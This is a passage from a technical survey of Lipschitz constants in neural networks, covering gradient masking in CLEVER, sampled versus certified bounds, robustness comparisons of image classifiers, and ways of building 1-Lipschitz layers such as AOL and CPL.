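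A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow ramp, which makes the constant finite but very large. The samples still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. With 512,000 samples of 784 pixels each, CLEVER tests about 400 million pixel values, so to have a reasonable chance of missing every ramp, the ramps can fill only about one part in 400 million of each step.

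Ordinary rounding error can accidentally have the same effect. At z = 20 the sigmoid s is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so the computed slope s(1 − s) is 0. Goodfellow's main practical concern is that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

The general name for this problem is gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines it as a network having gradients that don't help find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. Detecting it usually requires designing a stronger attack for the particular network, which can take a long time.

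Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intend CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can apply it as usual but treat its slope as 1 when computing gradients, which works because the staircase changes its input very little. They add that CLEVER avoids saturation in the final softmax by using the raw scores, and that sampling many points should escape small regions where the gradient is masked.

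They tested the replacement on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. Both lowered the scores, by 19% to 28%. For the runner-up class, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with fewer bits and to 0.115 with JPEG.

This resolves the staircase example, and Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows what causes the masking may be able to remove it. It does not help with masking that the user doesn't know about, such as saturated neurons deep inside the network. The score is also for a network with the staircase's slope replaced, so it is not a bound for the network in use.

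The same paper derives a second version of CLEVER for smooth activations such as tanh. If γ is the margin over the rival class, b the gradient norm at the input and h the largest curvature in the ball, the margin after a change of size ε is at least γ − bε − hε²/2. The radius is the ε at which this bound reaches 0. Since h is still estimated from samples, this version gives no guarantee either.

### The gap between samples and upper bounds

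Finlay and colleagues sampled no gradient norm above 14, while the products of the weight norms ranged from 10¹² to 10²³, at least about 70 billion times larger. For ResNet-50, a classifier with 50 layers, Khromov and Singh found that the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the estimate from 200,000 ImageNet images. The bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, because it grows exponentially with depth.

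Finlay and colleagues call their sampled values accurate but warn that the largest gradient norm over training data can be "a gross underestimate". They support the claim of accuracy by showing that the values are close to the smallest Lipschitz constant that a function fitting the training labels could have, which is 1.245 for CIFAR-100. This is a weak argument, because a network can fit the labels and still be far steeper than fitting them requires.

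Khromov and Singh checked this more directly on a problem with two inputs and three overlapping classes. The largest gradient norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2, or 6% higher, over a dense sample of a million points. The product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and the training points lay close to them. In Jordan and Dimakis's small networks, the exact constant was also closer on average to the sampled value than to the product bound.

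Dense sampling is impossible for ImageNet, so Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the largest gradient norms for ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, and blended them into a million new images. The gradient norms rose by less than a factor of two. Khromov and Singh conclude that sampling captures the "effective" constant, meaning the constant on and around the data, much better than the product bound does. The evidence supports this for blends of real images, but the test would have missed a steep region elsewhere or one too narrow for the blends to hit.

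### Changes with training and width

Khromov and Singh also tracked both measures during training, on small networks classifying a simplified version of MNIST. With hidden layers of 256 neurons, the largest sampled gradient norm grew by a factor of 63 and the product bound by a factor of 66. With 65,536 neurons, the factors were 40 and 10. The product bound matched the growth in the gradient norm closely in the narrow network but understated it by a factor of four in the wide one. An estimate from early in training may be far too low, so an engineer should measure the final weights.

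In convolutional networks of increasing width trained on CIFAR-100, the largest gradient norm, the average gradient norm and the product bound all rose until the network was just large enough to fit the training data and then fell, as did the error on test images. Beyond that point, wider networks look more stable by all three measures, which fits the law of robustness. Because the measures agree, the pattern is less likely to come from a flaw in one of them.

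Sampling can take a lot of computation. A full Jacobian for ImageNet has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and Khromov and Singh estimate that computing one for every training image would take almost as much computation as training the network. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) reduces the number of samples by concentrating them where gradients vary most. This helps most when the function is flat in some parts of the region and varies a lot in others. The paper reports improvements over LipMIP and LipSDP on problems where all the methods can run, but notes that the approach is still far from handling foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks.

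### Choosing between a sample and a proof

Suppose one network has a largest sampled gradient norm of 5 and a product bound of 10¹⁴, while a second has a sampled value of 10 and a bound of 10¹². The second network has the lower bound, but both bounds are so high that they may differ only because they are loose. It is better to rank these networks by their sampled values, which are actual slopes at inputs like those the networks will receive. These values show that the second network's constant is at least 10, but the first network's could still be larger.

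To compare two networks fairly, the engineer also has to sample both at the same inputs. Any search should take the same number of steps on each, since a longer search tends to find steeper places. To check for hidden gradients, the engineer can compare the gradient with the effect of a larger step. For example, Goodfellow's staircase has a gradient of 0, but changing a pixel by 1/255 changes the output. The engineer can also run an attack that uses only the network's outputs. If it succeeds at a distance smaller than the CLEVER score, the score is too high.

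A single sample can also show that a network fails a fixed limit. If the valve controller's slope must not exceed 4 points per bar, one measured slope of 5 disqualifies the controller. Samples can likewise expose a mistake in a claimed upper bound, as network A did for LipSDP's coupled multipliers. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) checked its proven bound this way at 1,000 test points and found no gradient norm above it.

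A proof is necessary if the network must never exceed the limit, or if an attacker can choose its inputs. When pressures are spread evenly over the range, the valve controller in the example encounters its steep stretch about once in 1,000 readings, which may be acceptable. But an attacker who controls the pressure can keep it there. If there are many candidate networks, the engineer can use samples to reject the steepest ones, then run the slower proofs only on the few that remain.

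## Comparisons of trained networks

In most of the comparisons described here, the network with the smaller Lipschitz constant resists attacks better. But the evidence comes from image classifiers, most of the constants are sampled estimates, and some networks don't follow this pattern.

### Certified bounds and attack failures

Xu and Sivaranjani compared two networks that classify MNIST digits. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other with Jacobian regularization, which penalizes large derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Both networks have three hidden layers of 128 neurons and at least 98% accuracy on unaltered test images.

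They computed local upper bounds around 20 digits with the fast variant of ECLipsE-Gen-Local, using balls of eight sizes. They then attacked the test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps to increase the classifier's error while keeping the total change within a set distance. The attack took 40 steps and used the same eight distances, in the Euclidean norm. These are the average bounds and the failure rates at five of them:

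| Radius | Bound, ordinary | Bound, regularized | Failures, ordinary | Failures, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/4 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 4.60% | 2.70% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The regularized network has the lower average bound and the lower failure rate at all eight radii, but the differences in bound and failure rate don't match in size. At a radius of 1/256, the ordinary network's bound is 2.4 times the regularized network's, but the failure rates differ by only 0.08 percentage points, or eight images in 10,000. At a radius of 1/2, the ordinary network's bound is only 1.3 times as high, but its failure rate is more than twice as high.

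The failure rates level off just below 2%, which is about the share of images that a network with 98% accuracy gets wrong without any attack. The smallest attacks therefore probably caused almost no failures, and only the larger radii give useful evidence about stability.

The bounds also vary from digit to digit in the smaller balls. At a radius of 1/64, they range from 37.4 to 44.7 for the ordinary network and from 31.4 to 41.0 for the regularized one. Because these ranges overlap, an engineer who computed each network's bound around a different digit could rank the networks in the wrong order.

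The regularized network's average certified radius over the 20 digits was 0.012, taking the best result for each digit. The attack could move images about 40 times as far, and over 95% of them still kept the correct label. The bounds may rank these two networks correctly, but both can probably tolerate much more change than the bounds guarantee.

### Sampled constants and robust accuracy

Earlier comparisons used sampled estimates. Yang and co-authors (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustly trained image classifiers had smaller local Lipschitz constants than ordinarily trained ones. For each image, they searched nearby for the point that gave the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios over the images.

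They also argued that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if images from different classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and each class's score is minus the distance from the input to the nearest known image of that class. Moving the input changes each score by at most the distance moved, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At a known image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores −2r or less, so the correct class keeps the highest score for any change smaller than r. This classifier may still get new images wrong, so the argument shows only that robustness is compatible with accuracy on known images.

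Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) repeated the measurement on a wider range of networks, including some from 2021, in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255. Their search moved both inputs of each pair, so it covered all the pairs that Yang and co-authors' method could consider, and more. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, using the same limit on pixel changes.

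Among networks with the same 28-layer architecture, the ordinarily trained one had the largest estimated Lipschitz constant at every layer. Croce and colleagues also plotted the output constant against robust accuracy for networks with various architectures. They report a "clear relationship" that confirms the finding of Yang and co-authors, but give no correlation coefficient.

The relationship between robustness and the Lipschitz constant was less consistent inside the networks. Among networks with the same architecture, the two most robust had the smallest constants at the output, but in the middle layers their constants were larger than those of all the others except the ordinary network. Croce and colleagues suggest that a different activation function may be responsible. Later layers can cancel a change that earlier layers amplify, so engineers should measure the constant of the whole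 network.

Differences in output scale may account for part of the relationship. Croce and colleagues found that most of the robust networks were underconfident, meaning that their predicted probabilities were lower than their actual accuracy. Scaling down a network's scores lowers both its confidence and its Lipschitz constant without making it more robust. To remove differences in scale, Croce and colleagues also divided each output vector by its length before computing the constant. The robust networks' constants were then of the same order of magnitude at every layer.

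### Width and depth

Comparing networks of different sizes avoids one problem with these studies, because all the networks can be trained the same way. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10. They used ten widths of each type and no special robustness training. For all three types, the wider networks made fewer errors under both PGD and AutoAttack.

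They compared these results with two measures of the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. The product bound did not meaningfully decrease as the networks got wider, so an engineer who relied on it would have missed the improvement in robustness. In Khromov and Singh's tests on CIFAR-100, by contrast, the product bound fell once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data. The product bound therefore does not reliably show how width affects robustness.

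The other measure was a sampled estimate. Gupta and colleagues added random noise to each test image 100 times and computed the norm of the gradient of the difference between pairs of class scores. The estimate for each network was the largest norm found. For the fully connected and residual networks, lower estimates coincided with higher robust accuracy. Gupta and colleagues do not report this pattern for the convolutional networks, although these also became more robust as their width increased.

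The noise had a standard deviation of 0.125 per pixel, so a noisy MNIST image, with 784 pixels, is typically at a Euclidean distance of 0.125 × √784 = 3.5 from the original. The attacked digits shown as examples had moved by at most 1.5 for the fully connected networks and 0.8 for the convolutional ones. The estimates therefore describe slopes farther from the test images than these attacked digits are, which may be one reason why the two measures did not always agree.

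Abuduweili and Liu varied both depth and width in nine fully connected MNIST networks. They measured certified robust accuracy for Euclidean changes of up to 1, using intervals carried through the network. Here are the narrowest and widest networks at each depth:

| Layers | Width | Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 76.0 | 94.2% | 86.4% |
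| 2 | 512 | 68.9 | 94.4% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 128 | 89.5 | 95.6% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 512 | 81.1 | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 128 | 102.5 | 96.5% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 512 | 94.5 | 97.1% | 59.3% |

Across the nine networks, a smaller Lipschitz constant goes with a higher certified robust accuracy, apart from one tie. At each depth, the widest network also has the highest ordinary accuracy, so certified robustness improves without a loss of ordinary accuracy.

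Comparisons between depths are harder to interpret. The two-layer networks have the smallest constants but are also the least accurate. Intervals usually get looser with each layer, so some of the fall from 87.1% to 59.3% may come from the method rather than the networks. Abduweili and Liu do not state how they computed the constants after training. Their certified accuracies are surprisingly high for ordinarily trained networks, given that Xu and Sivaranjani's regularized network had an average certified radius of only 0.012. The results need an independent check with adversarial attacks.

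### When the rankings disagree

Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, compared single networks with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks. They trained three MNIST networks, with two, four and five layers, and combined them in different ways. Some ensembles averaged the networks' outputs, while a stacked ensemble passed them to another network, which made the final decision.

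They estimated the local constants with the same formula as Yang and co-authors. The table gives these estimates and the robust accuracy under PGD:

| Network | Convolutional: constant | Convolutional: robust accuracy | Fully connected: constant | Fully connected: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 13.48 | 28.8% | 24.23 | 12.8% |
| Four layers | 4.65 | 79.5% | 18.59 | 45.7% |
| Five layers | 2.48 | 87.4% | 12.45 | 48.4% |
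| Average, more weight on small constants | 3.87 | 86.5% | 14.21 | 52.9% |
| Average, equal weights | 6.40 | 78.8% | 18.28 | 50.3% |
| Average, weights reversed | 7.20 | 38.3% | 20.37 | 51.9% |
| Stacked | 3.27 | 94.5% | 12.41 | 56.2% |

These networks have similar accuracy on unaltered images, between 97.8% and 99.1%, so differences in accuracy explain little of the variation. The seven networks in each column form 21 pairs. The network with the smaller constant is more robust in 20 of the convolutional pairs and 16 of the fully connected pairs. The pairs are not independent, because the ensembles contain the single networks.

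The two best convolutional networks are the five-layer network and the stacked ensemble. The five-layer network has the smallest constant, 2.48, but the stacked ensemble has higher robust accuracy with a constant of 3.27. Among the fully connected networks, the same two designs have almost the same constant, but their robust accuracies differ by about 8 percentage points. An engineer who chose the network with the smallest constant would pick the most robust fully connected network but not the most robust convolutional one.

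The stacked ensemble may have larger margins. The estimates also average over images, so a few very steep places can raise them without affecting most predictions, while robust accuracy depends on how many images the attack can push across a decision boundary. The attack may also work less well on the stacked ensemble because the gradients have to pass through an extra network.

The stated attack sizes are also doubtful. Tholeti and Kalyani give a size of 0.01 for PGD and 0.1 for the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step. But PGD reduced the accuracy of the two-layer fully connected network to 12.8%, compared with 38.1% for the single-step attack. An attack a tenth of the size is unlikely to have done so much more damage, so 0.01 may be a misprint or the size of each PGD step. This does not affect the comparisons between networks if every network faced the same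 attack.

Abuduweili and Liu's other experiments contain similar exceptions. One four-layer network, trained with a penalty on large weights, had a constant of 40.1 and a certified robust accuracy of 84.1%. The two-layer network of width 512 had a much larger constant, 68.9, but a higher certified robust accuracy, 87.1%. The two networks' ordinary accuracies were almost equal, at 94.0% and 94.4%. The looser intervals in the deeper network could explain this result, as could differences in margin, which Abuduweili and Liu say they left out of their analysis.

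A smaller Lipschitz constant can also accompany lower certified robustness within a single training run. Abuduweili and Liu tracked two networks during training and found that the constant kept rising, while certified robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The constant was therefore smallest when the networks had barely started to learn. Early in training, as the networks learned to classify the digits, their margins were probably growing faster than their constants.

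### Other explanations for the pattern

For Xu and Sivaranjani's regularized network, the bound was 59.96 in the ball of radius 1/2 around each of the 20 digits. The certified radii from that bound ranged from 0.00017 to 0.017, a factor of about 100, entirely because the margins differed. Comparing two networks only by their constants leaves out this variation.

Jacobian regularization lowers the Lipschitz constant because it directly penalizes large derivatives. Most of the leading networks in RobustBench used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. This can both lower the constant and raise robust accuracy. Comparing robustly and ordinarily trained networks therefore does not show whether the constant can predict which of two adversarially trained networks is more robust. Gupta and colleagues' comparison is more informative on this question because they trained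 all the networks of each type in the same way.

In the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, which allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the most robust network had an accuracy of 92.2% on unaltered images and 66.6% under attack. The ordinarily trained network had accuracies of 94.8% and 0%. The gain in robustness is much larger than the loss in ordinary accuracy, but the ordinarily trained network may make fewer mistakes in an application that rarely faces attacks.

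An attack can find images that a network gets wrong, but it can't prove that it has found them all. Croce and colleagues describe a network whose creators reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and repeating one of its attacks from 30 random starting points reduced it to 7.4%. An engineer who compared the reported 52.4% with another network's accuracy under a stronger attack could have wrongly concluded that this network was more robust.

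To avoid such errors, RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimization problem for each input. This makes the results more reliable, but the relationship between Lipschitz constants and robust accuracy may not hold for the excluded types. Gupta and colleagues checked their attacks for six known signs of failure and found none, which supports their result but does not rule out an unknown kind of failure.

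Xu and Sivaranjani compared only two networks, and a random guess would rank them correctly half the time. Testing the same pair at eight radii doesn't provide eight independent results. RobustBench includes many more networks, but a high overall correlation could still come mainly from the large difference between networks with ordinary training and those with robust training. An engineer usually chooses between candidates that are much more alike.

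### Unseen conditions

An engineer choosing a network before deployment needs to know whether a smaller bound predicts stability under conditions that the tests did not include. A direct test would rank networks of equal accuracy by a certified local bound and then expose them to new conditions. None of the six studies above that measured both Lipschitz constants and robustness did this. Xu and Sivaranjani came closest on the ranking by comparing certified bounds for two networks of similar accuracy, but they tested both with attacks on ordinary MNIST images.

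Croce and colleagues tested networks under new conditions but did not relate the results to Lipschitz constants. They used CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, a newly collected test set, and images from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy generally classified these images more accurately, but they were often more accurate on ordinary images too, which may explain part of the result.

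It is tempting to combine this with the earlier finding that networks with smaller constants have higher robust accuracy. But even if each relationship is fairly strong, a smaller constant need not go with better accuracy under new conditions. Suppose a small constant has a correlation of 0.7 with robust accuracy, and robust accuracy has a correlation of 0.7 with accuracy under new conditions. The correlation between a small constant and accuracy under new conditions can then be as low as

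0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = −0.02,

which is essentially zero. The engineer would have to measure this relationship directly.

An engineer can train several versions of each candidate network for the job, keep those with nearly the same accuracy, and record their certified bounds and margins before any further testing. The engineer can then measure how often each network's predictions change under the disturbances expected in use, such as a different camera or poor lighting. To test the Lipschitz bound, the engineer should also check whether it predicts these changes better than the margin alone.

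## Experiments that lower the constant during training

Comparing trained networks cannot show whether a small constant makes a network robust or only accompanies something else that does, such as adversarial training. To separate the two, an experimenter can train the same architecture twice on the same data, adding a constraint that lowers the constant in one run, and then attack both networks. If the constrained network resists the attacks better, by more than chance differences between runs can explain, the constraint caused the improvement.

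The constraint may still work by enlarging the margins, hiding gradients from the attack or changing the course of training, rather than by lowering the constant. Rosca and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers without a constraint at different learning rates, and the networks differed in smoothness throughout training although their test accuracy was the same. A given constraint may therefore restrict the network strongly at one learning rate and hardly at all at another.

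### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty adds the size of a gradient to the quantity that training minimizes. Finlay and colleagues penalize the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) with respect to the input image. For each batch of 128 images, they add 0.1 times the largest gradient norm.

Their CIFAR-10 network with a largest gradient norm of 1.32, described earlier, was almost exactly as accurate on unaltered images as the ordinary network with 13.70. It also made far fewer errors under PGD attacks of Euclidean size 0.1, 12.12% against 53.98%. The two networks differed in three ways, however. The flatter one had the penalty, adversarial training and an extra tanh layer that limits the scores. Finlay and colleagues also trained the other combinations:

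| Changes | Largest gradient norm | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.70 | 4.07% | 53.98% |
| Penalty | 3.22 | 4.28% | 19.13% |
| Tanh layer | 5.87 | 4.05% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training | 5.22 | 3.58% | 13.54% |
| Penalty and tanh layer | 0.96 | 4.18% | 19.64% |
| Penalty and adversarial training | 2.14 | 4.13% | 12.52% |
| Adversarial training and tanh layer | 2.40 | 3.80% | 12.71% |
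| All three | 1.32 | 4.08% | 12.12% |

The penalty alone reduces the gradient norm by about three quarters and errors under attack by nearly two thirds. But the network with the smallest gradient norm, 0.96, makes more errors under attack than the network with adversarial training alone, whose norm is 5.22. Adding the penalty to adversarial training more than halves the norm but prevents only one more error per 100 images.

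Adversarial training moves each image a short distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which increases the loss by about ε times the gradient norm. Training on these images is therefore roughly the same as penalizing the average gradient norm, while the explicit penalty targets the largest norm. The error rate is the fraction of images misclassified, so reducing the gradient around typical images may affect it more than reducing the largest gradient.

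Finlay and colleagues also tested the penalty alone on other networks, using three architectures, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all six cases, the largest gradient norm fell by 29% to 77%, and the error under attack fell by 7 to 35 percentage points. The two cases with the smallest fall in gradient norm also had the smallest fall in error under attack. The error on unaltered images changed by between −0.6 and +0.8 percentage points.

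This is good evidence that lowering the gradient norm makes these networks harder to fool with small changes. But at a distance of 1.5, the attack still fooled the penalized CIFAR-10 network in the table on every image. The gradient norms are sampled, so they give no guarantee, and the results don't include the spread over repeated training runs. Hidden gradients could also explain the improvement, especially with the tanh layer, although an attack that uses no gradients was weaker than PGD when Finlay and colleagues tried it on 1,000 images.

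*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) adds a proven bound on the Lipschitz constant, LipSDP, as a penalty to the loss of regression networks with one hidden layer. The method starts from a trained network and fixes its output weights and the on-off state of each neuron at each training point. The remaining problem is convex, so a solver can find its best solution, which is never worse than the starting network on the combined objective. The paper reports that on certain datasets the resulting networks are both more accurate and more robust to attack.

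### Building a 1-Lipschitz network

If every layer of a network is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network, and the engineer knows the bound before training starts. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for constraining layers this way into three groups. The first adds a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths. The matrices become only approximately orthogonal, so the bound is not strict. The second uses a formula that turns any matrix of trainable numbers into one with norm at most 1. The third, which includes LipNeXt, a 2026 design for billion-parameter networks, changes the optimizer so that the weight matrices stay orthogonal throughout training.

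The almost-orthogonal layer, or AOL, is one of the simplest formulas. It works as follows.

1. Take any matrix W of trainable numbers.
2. Compute G = WᵀW, whose entries are the dot products of the columns of W.
3. For each row i of G, add up the absolute values of the entries to get tᵢ.
4. Divide column i of W by √tᵢ. Call the result A.
5. The layer computes ReLU(Ax + b).

To see why A never lengthens a vector x, let zᵢ = xᵢ/√tᵢ, so that Ax = Wz. Then

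‖Ax‖² = Σ Gᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ| (zᵢ² + zⱼ²)/2 = Σ tᵢzᵢ² = ‖x‖².

The inequality holds because |zᵢzⱼ| is never more than the average of zᵢ² and zⱼ². The next step uses the symmetry of G. The bias cancels when we compare two inputs, and the ReLU never increases distances, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz for every choice of W and b.

Suppose the columns of W are (3, 2) and (1, 0). Their dot products form G, with rows (13, 3) and (3, 1), so t₁ = 16 and t₂ = 4. Dividing the columns of W by 4 and 2 gives the columns of A, (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The singular values of W are 3.70 and 0.54, and those of A are 1 and 0.25. Dividing all of W by its norm, 3.70, would also make the largest singular value 1, but it would reduce the other to 0.15.

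Training adjusts W freely and applies the formula at every step. After training, the engineer can store A and discard W, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. The weakness is the singular value of 0.25. Ignoring the activations, ten such layers in a row would shrink changes in that direction by a factor of about a million, and the network could no longer respond to them. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1. One way to produce them is to take the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θ is any square matrix. With two inputs, the result is a rotation.

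### Why the loss has to enlarge the margins

Once L is fixed at 1, the certified radius depends only on the margin. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 on this image, but a perturbation of about 0.07 can reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image with a margin of only 0.34.

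A 1-Lipschitz network trained only to get the labels right can have margins close to zero, so its certified radii are valid but too small to be useful. One remedy is to subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training. For a target radius of 0.5, the offset is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71. If the correct class scores 1.2 and the next-highest class scores 0.8, training treats the correct score as 0.49. The prediction then counts as a mistake, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra class that scores highest whenever the margin is too small to certify the target radius, and trains the network to score the correct class above it.

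The loss usually also has a temperature, a number that divides the scores before the loss is computed and then multiplies the loss. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified robust accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy more.

A calculation with two classes and no offset suggests why. At temperature 1, moving a misclassified image's margin from −0.1 to 0.1 corrects the classification and lowers the loss by 0.100. Moving an already correct image's margin from 2 to 3 lowers it by 0.078. Training may therefore increase the radius of some images even if others near the boundary are misclassified as a result. At temperature 0.1, the first change still lowers the loss by 0.100, while the second has practically no effect.

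### What norm-limited ReLU networks cannot compute

Some researchers argue that requiring a small constant restricts a network too much. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) shows that limiting the product bound rules out some very simple functions. For example, the absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but no plain ReLU network can compute it with a product bound below 2 in the ℓ∞ norm.

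The proof scores a function along a straight line through the inputs by adding the total change in slope to the size of the slope at each end. A linear function with slope 1 scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The slope of |x| goes from −1 to 1, so |x| scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A ReLU never raises this score, and a layer multiplies it by at most the layer's norm. A network with product bound k can therefore score at most 2k, so it needs k to be at least 2 to represent |x|. Each full wave of sin(x) adds 4 to the score, so a network that closely follows n waves needs a product bound of about 2n, although the true constant is still 1.

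Huster and colleagues say that the limit carries over to the Euclidean norm, but their reason is that a matrix's Euclidean norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. A column of two ones is a counterexample, with norms of 1.41 and 1. A deeper network can in fact get below 2. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). Then

|x| = 0.8√2 ReLU((p + q)/√2) + 0.4 ReLU((p − q)/2) + 0.4 ReLU((q − p)/2),

and the Euclidean norms of the three layers are √2, 1 and √1.6, which multiply to 1.79. The weaker claim survives, because Brau and colleagues cite a proof that plain ReLU networks cannot bring this product down to 1.

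Huster and colleagues also tested the effect by training MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons and a penalty on the product bound. A moderate penalty enlarged the region they could certify. Strengthening it reduced accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped enlarging the region, on both training and test images. The networks were therefore underfitting, meaning they could not fit even their training data. A penalty on a tighter bound, which treats both layers together, gave better results.

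Other activation functions remove the obstacle. MaxMin sorts its inputs in pairs, which changes their order but not their values. A network can compute |x| by multiplying x by 1/√2 and −1/√2, sorting the pair with the larger number first, and dividing the difference by √2. Both linear layers have norm 1, so the product bound is exactly 1.

Even the ReLU works inside a residual layer. A convex potential layer (CPL) computes x − (2/‖W‖²) W ReLU(Wᵀx + b) and is always 1-Lipschitz. With W = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. It is unknown whether the same holds for several outputs, and the proof does not show that training will find the right weights.

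### Decision boundaries and corners

A classifier needs only the right decision boundary, which is a weaker requirement than computing a particular function. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz and, as explained earlier, leaves its labels and certified radii unchanged. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore have any decision boundary that an ordinary ReLU network can.

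Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves the stronger result that any boundary that comes from a Lipschitz function also comes from one whose certificates are exact. With two classes, the score can be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by some distance changes this score by at most that distance, so the constant is 1, and the score's absolute value is the largest radius that can be certified.

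Leino also identifies an obstacle, which is that the points at a fixed distance from a corner form a curve, but the level lines of a ReLU or MaxMin network have corners because the network's scores are made of flat pieces.

The function max(x₁, x₂) has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and is negative only when both inputs are negative. At the point (0.8, 0.8), the score is 0.8, so the certified radius is also 0.8. The nearest point on the boundary is the origin, which is 1.13 away. With 100 inputs all equal to 0.8, the score is still 0.8 but the distance is 8, so the certified radius is ten times too small even though the constant is known exactly.

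Extra neurons can round a corner in the decision boundary with many short straight pieces. Leino trained MaxMin networks on artificial data around a right-angled corner. Two hidden neurons are enough for the best boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took 200. Smaller networks tended to blunt the corner, so having too few neurons could lower ordinary accuracy instead of leaving points uncertified. Leino proposes smooth activation functions as a remedy. The example has only two inputs and doesn't establish how many extra neurons an image classifier would need.

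### Training against the product bound

Kuang and colleagues use a smooth activation function to tighten the product bound. Their layer replaces each number v with the pair (λ cos(v/λ), λ sin(v/λ)), where λ is a positive number that training can adjust. The derivative of the pair is (−sin(v/λ), cos(v/λ)), which always has length 1, so the layer preserves the length of every small change and no neuron can die.

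The layer also needs no biases, because any sum of shifted waves such as sin(x + b₁) + sin(x + b₂) equals A cos x + B sin x for some A and B. If the two waves cancel, the weights A and B are both 0, so the product bound also falls to 0, as it should.

To train under a limit, Kuang and colleagues add μ times the product bound to the loss. They periodically multiply μ by the ratio of the current bound to the limit. If the bound is 20 and the limit is 10, μ doubles.

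On MNIST, they compared this method with AOL, CPL and two other constructions, SLL and Sandwich, at ten limits from 10 to 100. Their method had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. At a limit of 10, replacing the wave pair with a ReLU made the loss six times as high. But all these losses are tiny. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit, so tightening the limit tenfold lowered test accuracy by at most 0.74 percentage points. They ran no attacks, so the results do not show which method gives the most robust network.

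The choice of method mattered more for autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues limited each network's constant to 1, measured in a norm that the network learned along with its weights. When the networks compressed each image to 64 numbers, the mean squared training error per pixel, in thousandths, was 7.03 for their method, 9.29 for CPL and 12.02 for Sandwich. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, also scored 9.29. Every network had the same limit, so the differences between them come from how they were built and trained, although each network learned its own norm. The comparison included no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much the limit affected the error.

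### How much accuracy is lost

When a network outputs a number, lowering the constant sometimes unavoidably reduces accuracy. The pressure controller described earlier, for example, could not do its task with a constant below 5. A classifier with a constant of 1 can still represent any decision boundary, so any loss of accuracy must come from the radius that the engineer demands or from the method.

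Rosca and colleagues trained small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Dividing each layer's weights by their norm, which kept the constant at or below 1 everywhere, severely reduced accuracy, while a gradient penalty around the training points did not. Raising the limit to 10 also gave a much better fit, as did rescaling the data, since the constant depends on the units of the input. The temperature calculation suggests that accuracy also fell because, under a tight limit, correcting points near the boundary reduces the loss only slightly.

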